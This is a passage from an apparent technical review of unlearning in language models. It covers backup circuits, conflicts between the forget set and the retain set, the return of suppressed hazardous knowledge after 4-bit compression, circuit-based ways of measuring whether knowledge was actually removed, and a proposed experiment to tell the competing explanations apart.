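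Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for real backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They studied the GPT-2 small circuit that predicts which of two people receives a gift. The correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits. Disabling the circuit's three main heads reduced that lead by only 0.28 logits, because eight other heads compensated. Disabling all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

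To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with the main heads working and again with them disabled, then look for heads whose effect grows. In the examples above, B's effect grows from 0 to 2 when A is disabled, while N's shrinks from 0.7 to 0 when P is disabled. The test therefore distinguishes a dormant backup from released opposition. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.58 for EAP-IG on the intact model. Cheng and colleagues used EAP-IG to trace the circuits behind their difficulty results, so they could have missed the backups that make an item hard to remove.

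Some memorised passages survived when Hakimi and colleagues zeroed selected neurons, which is some evidence of redundancy in verbatim memorisation. The components that still supported those passages may have done so all along, rather than changing in response to the zeroing.

Self-repair happens while the weights stay fixed, whereas unlearning keeps changing them until the model stops giving the answer. If a backup takes over partway through, further updates should weaken it too. Redundancy may therefore mostly slow unlearning rather than prevent it, unless a backup becomes active only on prompts outside the forget set.

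### Conflicts between forgetting and retaining

If overlap protects an item, unlearning should get harder as the model has to keep more of its other abilities. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this overlap by tracing one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set. It then works out whether each component needs all of its inputs (AND) or any one of them (OR). A logic solver uses these rules to identify which components unlearning can safely change.

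Suppose an unwanted answer appears if either component A or component B works, and a retained ability needs both B and D. Stopping the answer means changing both A and B. Changing A is safe, but changing B would damage the retained ability, as would changing D, which should stay as it is. Without the redundancy, if the unwanted answer needed A and B together, changing A would be enough and the overlap at B would be harmless.

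The method first trains the safe components to forget, then trains the conflicting ones on both the forget and retain sets. Chen and colleagues tested it on hazardous cybersecurity and biology questions with Zephyr-7B-beta, and on toxic responses with Llama 2 7B. Each retain set covered a specific task, such as classifying a sentence's sentiment. For the cybersecurity questions, 32–44% of the units were in conflict, depending on the retained task, and only 4–16% were safe to edit. After unlearning, the share in conflict fell to 16–35%.

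These figures probably overstate the overlap. The paper calls the units neurons but describes the circuits' nodes as MLPs and attention matrices, which are more likely to serve several purposes than single neurons are. The method also assumes that when several inputs add up, forgetting requires changing all of them and retaining requires keeping all of them, which makes conflicts more likely.

The results still fit the overlap explanation. Increasing the number of retained tasks from one to ten made unlearning less effective and improved general performance. Treating the conflicting components separately also helped. Training all the weights in the second stage instead lowered accuracy on the retained sentiment task by 26 percentage points and hardly changed forgetting.

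However, the method did not solve the problem. After the model unlearned the cybersecurity questions, its average score on unrelated tests fell from 62.4% to between 38.8% and 45.8%. These scores were only slightly better than with the best earlier method. Accuracy on the retained tasks often rose above its original level, in one case from 72.9% to 99.2%. The model had evidently learned those tasks during unlearning, so the unrelated tests are a better measure of what it kept.

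### Suppression and removal

A model can still contain information that it no longer gives in its answers. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hong and others that measured the knowledge left inside models after unlearning and found that existing methods failed to remove it. Hong's team also tried editing the MLP layers that held this knowledge, but found no practical method that worked.

Lower numerical precision can also reveal suppressed information. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits, which means rounding it to one of 16 levels. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculate that the closest levels in Llama 3.1 8B are about 0.00084 apart, while unlearning spread over the whole model changes a typical weight by about 0.000001. Only about one weight in 840 would then round to a different level. Sadhu and colleagues argue that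 compression therefore undoes the unlearning.

Their results only partly support this. Gradient ascent lowered Llama's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression raised it to just 31.0%. If rounding had cancelled the edit, accuracy should have returned to about 76%. One possible reason is that the few weights that change level move by a full step, so the average change stays about the same. Recovery was larger in other cases. SimNPO lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 53.7% to 27.0%, and compression restored half of the loss. Sadhu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that reported recovery of up to 83%.

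Their own method, MANSU, uses EAP-IG to choose ten MLP layers between layer 14 and layer 31, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It trains only these layers and enlarges small changes so that they survive rounding. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 43.0%, then to 39.0% after compression, with an MMLU score of 57.3%. NPO, which does not use circuits, did almost as well, with accuracy of 44.3% before compression and 42.3% after, and an MMLU score of 56.3%. With randomly chosen layers, MANSU gave 50.0% accuracy before compression and an MMLU score of 47.0%, so the choice of layers helped, at least compared with that one random selection.

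If an edited model can produce the information again after compression, that is good evidence that the edit had left it in the model. If the model still can't produce it, that is much weaker evidence of removal, because a large enough change to a late layer could survive the rounding and block the answer without removing the information.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore also trace the original circuit again after unlearning. Their Circuit Attribution Divergence is

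$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e - s'_e|}{\sum_e |s_e|}$$

where $s_e$ and $s'_e$ are the attribution scores of edge *e* before and after. If two edges go from scores of 4 and 1 to scores of 1 and 1, CAD is 3/5 = 0.6. A value close to zero means that the circuit still works as before. On the biology questions, LUNAR, a method that redirects the model's activations, scored 0.04, and MANSU scored 1.14.

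A high CAD does not prove that the information was removed. SimNPO scored even higher, 1.43, but it also reduced MMLU to 29.5%, so the high score may reflect general damage. Sadhu and colleagues also measure how much activity changes outside the circuit to detect such damage. But neither measure rules out suppression by a late edit. The scores for early edges depend on how strongly those edges affect the output, so blocking a late step can lower those scores even if the early layers still supply the fact. CAD also covers only the original circuit, so it would miss a backup elsewhere. Probes and retraining on related examples test more directly whether the information is still there.

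### An experiment to separate the explanations

Comparing early and late edits on matched easy and hard items would test only the first explanation. To test all three, researchers could measure the gap between the two groups in how much survives unlearning, then find out which of three changes closes it:

1. They would compare edits to the lookup layers with edits to an equal number of weights in late layers.
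2. They would disable each item's main circuit and look for components whose effect grows. One run would edit the main circuit and these backups, while another would edit the main circuit and an equal number of other components.
3. They would repeat the runs without the retain set, stopping as soon as each item had gone, and record the damage to other abilities.

After each run, researchers would rephrase the questions, retrain the model on half of the deleted items and test it on the rest. A model that had never seen any of the items would go through the same retraining, to show how many answers it could guess.

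If hard items survive because edits reach the wrong depth, training the lookup layers should close the gap without editing the backups or dropping the retain set. If redundancy protects them, editing the backups should close the gap, but editing other components should not. If overlap protects them, dropping the retain set should make hard items disappear as quickly as easy ones, but with more damage to other abilities. The gap might also close only when the researchers both edit the backups and drop the retain set, which would mean that the backups themselves serve other abilities, like component B in the logic example.
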